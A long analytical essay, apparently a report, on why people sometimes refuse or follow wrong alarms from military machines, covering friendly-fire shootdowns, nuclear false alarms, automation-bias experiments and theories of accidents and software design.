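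It is less clear what other captains will have learned about the consequences of firing wrongly. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. The Washington Times and Eyer describe his departure as a normal change of command, although Eyer was sure that Hodges's career was over. The Navy says it held people accountable but has not said whom or how.

### Flight 752: a misaligned radar and no reply

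Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran's air-defense crews were waiting for the United States to retaliate. A mobile missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, fired two missiles at the airliner soon after takeoff, and all 176 people aboard died.

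According to the final report of Iran's accident investigators in March 2021, the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport on a normal route, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. He reported the target, but the message never reached the center that coordinated air defense. The rules required the center's approval to fire, but he fired without it. A Guards commander had said shortly after the shootdown that the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

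The operator in Tehran was not allowed to fire without a reply from the coordination center, so the missing reply should have protected the airliner. This rule was safer for airliners than the one on Gettysburg, which let the cruiser shoot if the carrier did not answer. But it relied on the operator to obey it when he believed that a missile was heading for the capital and could not reach anyone to ask. A physical lock that only the center could release would have prevented the shot. It would also have left the unit useless against a real attack whenever the link failed, and an enemy might well try to make it fail.

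This account relies heavily on Iran's own statements. A forensic team set up by the Canadian government, which had little access to the evidence, reported in June 2021 that it had found no sign of premeditation. But it judged Iran's explanation misleading and superficial, and blamed senior officials for keeping the airspace open to airliners while expecting an attack. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers without relying on the operator's judgment.

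If the Iranian version is right, automation bias may have contributed, since the operator accepted a wrong position from his equipment. But people had set up the equipment incorrectly, and no instruction to fire appeared on his display. Like the Vincennes crew, he could have checked the contact against departures from a nearby airport, if he had had the information and the time.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

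Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aviators survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake.

Many people assumed this meant a missile battery on the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to the dangers of automated weapons and said the consensus pointed to a Patriot. It offered no evidence that automation had caused the shootdown, and said the public might never learn whether software or people were to blame.

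By then The Wall Street Journal had reported a different explanation from three unnamed people familiar with the first reports, who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but found it plausible. All the crews had survived, and video of one jet showed damage more typical of a small air-to-air missile than a heavier one fired from the ground. The report is also compatible with the official statement, since a fighter hunting drones is part of a country's air defenses.

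If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, the shootdown is a poor example of a machine acting before a person could stop it. The pilot would have had to decide three times to attack. He might still have relied on a wrong label or a bad instruction from a controller, but nothing published so far shows that he did.

Even less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Two days later, Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026: *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It was not clear whether anything had hit the F-16. The command has not said what kind of aircraft targeted it, what that crew saw or whether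 anyone tried to stop them. A full investigation is under way.

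## How often do people overrule a wrong machine in experiments?

In experiments, people have gone along with a wrong machine from about 8 percent to about 65 percent of the time. The low figure comes from military cadets identifying aircraft, and the high one from students in a simulated cockpit. The tasks were too different for either figure to serve as a general rate. Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful because the experimenter can give the same task to people with and without a machine, which is impossible for a crew that has already fired.

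### An aid that failed twelve times in an hour

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 of these events in a little over an hour.

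Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could catch every mistake by looking at another part of the same screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students who had never had an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six, so the aid must have caused most of these errors of omission. Errors of commission were even more common, with students following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

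The aid still raised the students' total scores. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with the middle row worked out by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

This scoring treats every event as equally important. If a mistake on one of the twelve events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on any other, the students would have been better off without the aid. A machine can therefore improve average performance and still do more harm than good if its few errors are the most harmful ones.

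On average, the students thought the aid had announced about 81 percent of events, when it had announced 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Their attitude to responsibility was a better predictor. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). But they answered this question afterwards, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

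### Pilots, partners and reminders to check

Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerized cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check the automation.

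Some pilots also remembered seeing expected information that had not been there. The Vincennes crew remembered altitudes that the data tapes contradict. An operator's sincere account is therefore weak evidence of what the screen showed.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to watch the displays and did multiplication problems. On average, about 31 percent of unannounced events were missed in this experiment. At that rate, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10 percent, but the pairs did no better than the students working alone.

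The multiplication problems may have distracted the second student. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. In a related NASA experiment, two-pilot crews also made automation errors, but the experiment included no pilots working alone for comparison.

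Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Students followed fewer wrong instructions when the training explained how people come to rely too much on such aids and described the two kinds of error. They still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, and they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

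### Telling friends from enemies

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested two aids for foot soldiers. The 24 participants guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot only enemies, whom they could recognize by their weapons, uniforms and movements. One aid, an IFF device on the rifle, lit up when the participant queried a friendly soldier. The other, a handheld display, showed where friendly soldiers were. Both aids sharply reduced shootings of friends and slightly increased shootings of enemies.

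Participants leaned toward holding fire with the IFF device, as they did with no aid, but toward shooting with the display. The display may have had this effect because a map of friendly soldiers makes it tempting to assume that anyone not on it is an enemy.

That assumption fails if the map is out of date. In a second experiment, also with 24 people, Bryant and Smith delayed the display by ten seconds. Participants shot significantly more friends, and it made no difference whether they knew about the delay. A soldier who knows that the display is ten seconds old still doesn't know where his friends are now. The new watch on USS Gettysburg did not know that the IFF was faulty, but the experiment suggests that telling them might not have been enough unless they also had another way to identify the jets.

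*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a similar test with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they shot, but had no significant effect on how many enemies they missed. With only twelve soldiers, the test could have failed to detect a modest effect on missed enemies. Still, in both experiments a faulty aid mainly increased the number of friendly targets shot.

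### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

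Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. But the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so it contradicted a participant's first answer only about half the time. If people seldom changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed nearly half of the answers that it contradicted.

Deferring to the AI was often reasonable, because people who can barely do a task lose little by following advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average participant identified 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Participants who identified all five practice aircraft changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

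People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice, doing so 25 percent of the time. The rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

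The low rate among participants who knew the most about AI is less certain, because there were few of them. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The rate also counts both good and bad changes. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased, which is better evidence that the knowledge helped.

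People found a human analyst more persuasive than an AI when they were told both had finished testing, but found the AI more persuasive when told both were still in testing. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to anyone who seems competent. The air adviser on Vincennes showed this kind of deference when he trusted his colleagues' reports without checking his own screen.

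In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment*) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, and the civilians did so 18.2 percent of the time. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Both are somewhat too low, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer as the AI, so they could not switch to it.

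Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career, identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly compared with the civilians' 52 percent, and took the test three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. The adjustments account for some of these differences, but not for the kind of person who goes to West Point. Cadets were also less willing to change their answers whether the adviser was human or AI, so stubbornness may explain part of their advantage.

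Cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when it had supposedly finished testing and 4.6 percent when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The advisers described as tested were wrong just as often as the others. It was still sensible for cadets to believe what they were told, but the same habit could mislead an officer whose superiors overrate a system, as the Army did with Patriot.

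### Rejecting a machine that is right

In the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's good advice in favor of their own judgment. If the advice is a warning of an attack, the result is a wrong refusal.

Kahn and colleagues report that rejecting correct AI advice was far more common than automation bias in both of their groups, occurring in 45 percent of trials for the civilians and 44 percent for the cadets. These figures are probably much too high. The civilians' percentage is a share of 1,592 trials, which is close to the total number that should have included AI advice (702 civilians, with five easier rounds each and advice in four rounds out of nine, gives about 1,560). It therefore seems to cover every trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A civilian who was right from the start and kept the answer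 would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports the reverse pattern. 91 students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. Some of them had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. These students wrongly relied on the aid at a rate of 27 percent and wrongly rejected it at a rate of 13 percent. Wrong reliance was more common at all three accuracy levels.

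Medical research gives a clearer idea of how many mistakes people would add by rejecting a good machine. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. They were right 87.2 percent of the time on their own and 96.4 percent with an AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, or fewer than two in every 100 readings. Ignoring the AI would have avoided those mistakes but led to about nine more per 100 overall.

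Seeing a machine fail can make people too suspicious of it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after one failure, even if it was normally very reliable. Similar distrust may explain why Echo Battery refused to fire at fifteen missile tracks the day after it helped shoot down a friendly aircraft, although in that case the distrust was apparently justified.

Kahn and colleagues also give the Vincennes shootdown as an example of harmful algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That describes the event poorly. The track carried the label "assumed enemy", and the men who reported a descent apparently thought they were passing on what the system showed, which means they didn't know its actual output and so couldn't have rejected it.

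### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Participants in all of these experiments saw many machine errors. Skitka's aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, and Horowitz and Kahn's AI was wrong half the time. A missile crew, by contrast, might go through a whole deployment without seeing a serious error.

The difference matters because people check a machine less when it is nearly always right, so improving it can make its remaining errors more dangerous. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

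Part of the reason is that checking takes effort. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *L* the loss from following it when it is, and *c* the effort of a check, measured on the same scale as *L*. If a check would always expose the error, it is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 50 times *c*, for example, checking is worthwhile when the machine is wrong more than once in 50 times. By that standard, Skitka's students should have checked every instruction, but with a machine that errs once in 1,000 times they could reasonably have stopped checking.

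For a crew that might shoot down an airliner, *L* is so large that checking is worthwhile even if only one output in 1,000 is wrong, provided there is time. But checking takes effort every time, and after hundreds of correct outputs the crew has never seen it make a difference, so they learn from experience that it isn't worthwhile.

This suggests that people should practice with machines that fail more often than real ones do. Skitka's students offer a little support for this, since those who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's discussion has this relationship the other way round, but the table of results does not support that reading. But the students who caught the most errors would also have counted the most, so noticing failures may have resulted from checking rather than caused it.

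Time pressure and workload probably make checking rarer, but these experiments do little to measure their effects. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Those rounds differed in the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so either could have caused the increase. Relying more on advice is also sensible when the aircraft is harder to see. Skitka gave every student the same workload, so that experiment could not test the effect of changing it. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve the students' tracking of the target, so they apparently gave up watching the gauges without gaining much attention for anything else.

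Changing what the machine shows people is a more promising remedy than reminders. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people made better use of an automated aid when it gave them more information about its advice. Feedback meant to bring their trust into line with the aid's accuracy did not help. In a hiring experiment described by BrainFacts, people judged candidates better when the AI rated several qualities separately instead of giving a single score, but stressing that the final decision was theirs made no difference. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, also favors designs that get people to verify the machine's output themselves. It warns that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

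### What the laboratory leaves out

Nobody in these experiments thought a wrong answer would kill them. The effect of fear on the results would depend on which mistake people feared. Bryant and Smith thought participants in earlier pilot studies had been too cautious because they worried about shooting friends, so they told their own participants that enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage and had to be stopped. If a few sentences can make people readier to shoot, a missile that seems to be heading for them could have a much stronger effect. A frightened crew would probably accept the label "missile" too easily and the label "friendly" not easily enough, and this difference would not show up in an average rate of following advice.

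Skitka's main result depends less on fear. The students had accurate gauges in front of them and knew they were accurate, but still followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. The identification supervisor on Vincennes was in a similar position, because he could have compared his console with the main Aegis record. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check the screen against, and Petrov had little more, so we can infer very little about their cases from the high error rate of students who ignored good evidence.

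Laboratory findings on errors of omission are also hard to apply to combat. The students in Skitka's experiment did nothing when their aid failed to report something, but the crew of Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets when the IFF failed to identify them. Bryant and Smith's IFF device comes closer, because an unlit lamp could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken device, but their second experiment tested a delay in the map, not an IFF failure.

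The laboratory experiments also left out rank. Skitka assigned the roles of pilot and co-pilot at random, so a student who noticed a mistake only had to tell another student. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people with correct information had to persuade a captain. This difference should make a second person even less useful on a ship than in the laboratory, although real crews have trained together and the students had not.

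Training and experience help crews, but not reliably. The NORAD officers of 1979 and 1980 did much better than Skitka's students, but they routinely doubted warnings and had other sensors to consult. Patriot operators were also professionals, yet Hawley found them repeating old mistakes in tests.

An alarm that comes once in a career is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Each participant can supply only one observation, because after the first surprise they know another may be coming. If operators accepted such an alarm 10 percent of the time, an experimenter would need about 140 trained operators to measure that rate to within five percentage points. Each would first have to work months or years of routine shifts, and then believe the attack was real.

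## What separates the refusals that worked from those that failed?

When a refusal worked, someone else would usually still have had time to correct it a few minutes later if it had been wrong. Most people who fired believed that they or the people they were defending would be killed if they waited. The other fairly consistent difference is whether correct information reached someone who could stop the shot. Extra time and weapons that held fire by default helped less reliably. But these patterns come from a handful of famous cases, and several explanations fit them.

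### The cases side by side

Where accounts disagree, the table gives the range or notes the dispute.

| Case | Time | Default | Independent evidence | Cost of a wrong refusal | Practical power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | | | | | |
| B-59, 1962 | Unknown, but short | The captain's dive goes ahead | A signal lamp on an American ship | Perhaps the submarine and its crew | Arkhipov equaled the captain in rank |
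| American warning posts, November 1979 | Under six minutes | The warning spreads, but nobody launches without the President | Satellites and radars, visible at several posts | Lost minutes of warning | Doubting alarms was routine |
| Petrov, 1983 | Under 5 to 15 minutes | The alarm probably goes up the chain anyway | Almost none yet | Lost minutes of warning | He could call the alarm false but not stop a launch |
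| Alpha Battery, 2003 | More than Echo Battery had | Unclear | None, only a closer look at the same track | Deaths wherever the missile landed | Officers delayed despite orders to launch |
| **Fired** | | | | | |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes | No shot | USS Sides's radar and the airline schedule | The ship and its crew | The captain had it, but he left an officer's doubt unexplored |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Under 10 seconds to a minute | Disputed | Almost none | The battery's soldiers | Training had taught the crew to trust the system |
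| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | Launch, once launchers were ready | Several radars agreed, probably because of one shared error | The battery's soldiers | The officer apparently didn't realize he was releasing missiles |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Ten seconds, by an Iranian commander's account | No shot | Airport departures, which the operator could not check | People in Tehran | He could hold fire but could not reach his superiors |
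| Gettysburg, 2024 | About two minutes | No shot unless the captain ordered it | The carrier's landing controllers | The ships' crews | The captain had it, but warnings did not get through to him |

The cases divide best by what would have happened if a refusal had been wrong. If Petrov or the American officers had dismissed a real attack, radar should have exposed the mistake before the warheads landed, and the decision to retaliate belonged to people far above them. The crews that fired thought a missile or a hostile aircraft was minutes or seconds away, and nobody else could have corrected a wrong decision to hold fire. Arkhipov's case fits this pattern only partly, because his submarine might have been under attack. Echo Battery's doesn't fit, because it refused to fire at fifteen missile tracks the day after it helped shoot down an F/A-18, although its officers could not be sure that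 all fifteen were false.

This difference is hard to separate from others. The warning officers worked in peacetime and were many steps away from a weapon, while the crews that fired were in or near combat and controlled the last step. Either peacetime or distance from a weapon could also make refusing easier.

In most of the failures, someone had independent evidence. USS Sides had its own radar data showing the airliner climbing, and the carrier's controllers were bringing in the jet that Gettysburg shot down. The crews lacked a reliable way to get such evidence to the captain and make him consider it. In the refusals that worked, American warning officers had sensor data at their own posts and an open telephone line to one another. Petrov was the exception among the successes, because he had almost nothing to check the computer against and relied on what he knew about the software and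 American strategy.

Time matters less than one might expect, although an operator with ten seconds can check almost nothing. Beyond that, extra time helped people who had something to check and used the time to check it. Officers at two American command posts saw within a minute that the attack reported in November 1979 made no sense. Rogers had nearly four minutes and still fired, and the admiral's staff on the carrier near the cruiser Gettysburg let almost five pass without ordering the cruiser to stop.

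A safe default was not enough to prevent a mistaken launch. On Vincennes, on Gettysburg and in Tehran, the weapon would not have fired if the person in charge had done nothing, but in each case that person chose to fire. An unsafe default, where the weapon fires unless someone stops it, left much less room for error. One misunderstood order was enough to launch two Patriot interceptors.

A person can stop an action that is already under way, as an officer did during the Cuban missile crisis. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) retells the episode from Scott Sagan's research. On 25 October 1962, a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, the one that meant nuclear war had begun, and pilots started their engines and headed down the runway. The officer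 stopped them by driving onto the runway.

Standing also mattered, but it didn't depend only on rank. On B-59, Arkhipov could cancel the captain's dive because he was the captain's equal, whereas the petty officer who objected was sworn at. The officer on Vincennes who suggested the aircraft was an airliner got only a raised hand in reply. But in Kuwait in 2003, an employee of the company that made Patriot, who had no military authority, yelled at soldiers not to shoot, and they didn't. They had reason to think he knew something about false tracks.

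### How sure should a person be before acting?

The rule for the museum guard also applies to these cases. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *M* the harm of ignoring a true attack, and *F* the harm of acting on a false one. Refusing is better when *p* is below *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half. If *F* is a thousand times *M*, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, so the person should refuse unless they are more than 99.9 percent sure that the alarm is true.

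*M* is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the attack's total harm. Shooting down a missile saves the people it would have killed, but retaliating against a nuclear attack does not save those already killed. The ability to retaliate may still deter attacks.

Petrov had to choose whether to report an attack, so *F* for him was the expected harm from a false report. Suppose a false report had one chance in 1,000 of starting a war that would kill 500 million people. *F* is then 500,000 expected deaths. *M* is the number of deaths that would result from the minutes lost by dismissing a real attack. If *M* is 500, *F* is a thousand times larger and he should have refused at almost any odds. If *M* is 500,000, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the 50-50 odds he later said he had felt. If *M* is five million,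 the threshold drops to 9 percent and he should have reported an attack.

The Soviet military did not expect to need those minutes to retaliate. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a Soviet document in which planners expected to lose about 85 percent of their mobile launchers in an attack and still destroy 80 American targets with the rest. The lost minutes might have mattered more to civilians, if anyone had used them to send people to shelters. So *M* was probably much smaller than the harm of a nuclear attack, but nobody can say it was a thousand times smaller than *F*.

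The computer had probably already sent the alarm up the chain of command. If so, Petrov's report would have had less effect, whether he was right or wrong. *F* and *M* would both be smaller, and if they shrank by the same proportion, the threshold would not change.

The threshold for a Patriot crew is far lower. In 1991 a Scud that Patriot had failed to intercept hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. If every missile that got through did as much damage, and every wrong shot killed one pilot, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile was above 1 in 29, or about 3.4 percent. If there were 200 false missile tracks in the 2003 war, an unchecked missile symbol had about a 4 percent chance of marking a real missile, which was barely enough to justify firing.

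Dhahran was an exceptionally deadly hit. If the average missile would kill five people, the threshold for firing rises to 17 percent, and a crew should refuse to fire at a symbol with no other evidence behind it. However, the soldiers expected chemical warheads and would have been among the dead, so they had reasons to set the threshold low. A crew in that position can shoot down a friendly aircraft without misjudging anything. Protecting the pilots therefore requires fewer false tracks or a faster way of checking them.

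Petrov could also change his mind, because he still had about fifteen minutes of radar coverage to come. When someone refuses to act now but keeps watching, *M* includes only the harm done before the next piece of evidence arrives. The Tornado appeared to be a missile heading straight for the battery, so that crew probably would not have had time to reverse a refusal.

### One refusal in a thousand alarms

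Suppose the air-defense system on a group of ships raises 1,000 alarms over many years. Of these, 900 are real attacks that would each kill an average of 30 people if the crew ignored them. Another 99 are false alarms with nothing in the sky. One is an airliner with 300 people aboard.

A fully automatic system fires every time and kills the 300 people on the airliner. An operator who approves the other 999 shots but refuses that one saves them all. Refusing the other 99 false alarms would have saved only missiles. But the operator's approval rate would be 99.9 percent, compared with 100 percent for someone who never checked anything, so anyone who examined the record might well conclude that the operator approved shots without checking them.

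Accident statistics are also a weak test of the veto. If airliners cause one alarm in 1,000 on average, a run of 1,000 alarms has a 37 percent chance of including none caused by an airliner. The veto would then appear to have been worthless.

Ten wrong refusals would lead to 300 deaths, which would cancel the gain from sparing an airliner with 300 people aboard, and ten is only about 1 percent of the real attacks. That calculation assumes the operator always recognizes the airliner. If the operator recognized it only one time in three, roughly how often students in Skitka's flight simulator rejected a wrong instruction, the veto would save 100 lives on average, and four wrong refusals would lead to more deaths than that.

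Nobody has measured how often operators would dismiss a warning of a real nuclear attack, because no such warning has ever occurred. Katzenstein writes that operators who received warnings of hostile missiles concluded "without fail" that the system had malfunctioned, because they did not believe that nuclear war could happen. If that is true, their record is weak evidence of good judgment, since they would have dismissed a real warning too. But the Americans who handled the 1979 and 1980 false alarms compared sensors before deciding, so they might have reached a different answer if the sensors had confirmed the warning.

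### Character, time and culture

Many retellings attribute the successful refusals to the character of the people who made them. Chatham House concludes that individual decisions, often ones that broke protocol, have averted disaster on several occasions. Character surely played some part. Petrov had to tell his superiors that a prized computer was wrong, and he believed his colleagues would have reported an attack.

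The refusals that worked did not all involve disobedience. The American officers followed their procedures when they compared sensors. Petrov may have broken a rule by distrusting the computer, but Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), says Petrov reported his judgment up the chain of command. Arkhipov overruled a captain's order, but he held a senior post in the brigade.

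Echo Battery's refusal is even harder to explain by character. In the day between the fatal launch and the refusal, its officers had seen how wrong the screen could be, but they had not become braver or wiser.

Time pressure explains some of the differences that character does not. Alpha Battery's officers had longer to look than Echo's and avoided Echo's mistake. But Alpha was also farther from the front and its soldiers were probably in less danger, which gave its officers another reason to wait. Time pressure cannot explain why the carrier's staff stayed silent for so long after Gettysburg announced it was firing.

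Organizational culture is another possible explanation. In high-reliability organizations, people stay alert to small signs of trouble and defer to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness" and says Patriot units lacked it in 2003 and still did in 2017.

This fits the American warning posts well, because their officers conferred about possible attacks twice a week and expected most signals to mean nothing. But such a culture can be limited to one crew. The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier, whose flight deck is a standard example of high reliability, when it shot down a jet that was about to land on the carrier. The two ships had spent little time together, so the cruiser's crew had little chance to pick up any good habits from the carrier's crew.

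### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which Sagan applied to the NORAD alarms. According to *Machine Failing*, a "tightly coupled" system needs central control because trouble spreads quickly, but its complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand what is going wrong. No chain of command can fully meet both needs.

After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force required central permission for every shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but getting permission took too long to stop a ballistic missile. The carrier group in the Red Sea let its cruiser fire unless the staff objected, and the staff did not object in time.

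Coupling also helps explain why nuclear false alarms have ended better than false tracks in air defense. According to Podvig, Soviet weapons in peacetime physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command, and the General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of an attack, normally from nuclear explosions. A false alarm would have run into several such delays, while a Patriot battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready had none between the false track and the launch.

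B-59 had fewer barriers to a launch than the Soviet missile forces did. Podvig writes that the navy gave crews custody of nuclear torpedoes once they were aboard, and that Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have blocking devices, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. If Savitsky had decided to break his orders, he would have needed his crew's cooperation but no code from Moscow. Arkhipov's intervention therefore removed more danger than Petrov's decision did, even if a launch was still several steps away.

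The theory is less convincing for accidents that people saw coming. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, which he takes to mean that unexpected interactions made them inevitable. But he also recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. The coincidence of a false track and White's aircraft may be a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Missing IFF codes, or an IFF that failed about eleven times a day, as Gettysburg's did, are ordinary faults that somebody could have fixed or reported.

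Sagan compared Perrow's normal accident theory with the high-reliability school in his study of American nuclear forces. According to Katzenstein, he found strong evidence for both but sided with Perrow because organizations actively resisted learning from their mistakes. That resistance is a good reason to expect more accidents, but it differs from Perrow's reason, because an organization can learn to fix its faults without simplifying its technology.

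### Software built without its users

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, thinks both schools start their analysis too late. They look at what a military organization did with a system after it arrived, when contractors and procurement officials had already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of those decisions were made in the earliest design stage.

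In his "software development lifecycle theory," he blames the waterfall model, the one-way process he criticized in the Patriot case. Under this model, users try a product only when it is nearly finished. It produces confusing displays and faults that cost too much to fix, and it leaves designers unaware of how crews will actually use a system. The Patriot at Dhahran failed because a timing error grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists had written a correction, but they treated it as a low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

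His third accident, after Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, did not involve a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Its touch-screen system let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. Crews had been disabling the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The captain habitually ran the system in a backup mode because he did not understand some of its automatic functions, and that mode removed built-in safeguards. High-reliability researchers usually praise experienced operators for working around bad procedures, but the captain's workaround made a collision more likely.

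For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run built it in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the surge of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single mission, and that a failure would have been less deadly than in his other cases.

He chose accidents that illustrate the two rival theories well, so they are a fair place to look for what those theories miss. He also admits that the conditions for all three explanations are often present together. But he examines three accidents and only one success, all of them American. A stronger test would include systems that contractors built by the waterfall model and crews used for years without a serious accident. Other Aegis cruisers had the same altitude display as Vincennes and did not shoot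 down airliners, and Alpha Battery had the same software as Echo.

So Ding's theory is better at explaining why crews had poor information than why a particular crew fired. Poor information is a large part of the answer for the Patriot shootdowns, since the operators had little else to rely on. It matters less for Gettysburg, where faulty software made the IFF unreliable but the outgoing watch could have told its replacements about the problem.

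Petrov's case, which Ding does not discuss, gives the theory some support. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the designers of the Soviet warning satellites took particular pride in having computers rather than people assess the data. Petrov was an operator who had also worked on the software, and he knew where it was weak. A waterfall process keeps that kind of knowledge from the people at the console.

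### Why famous cases mislead

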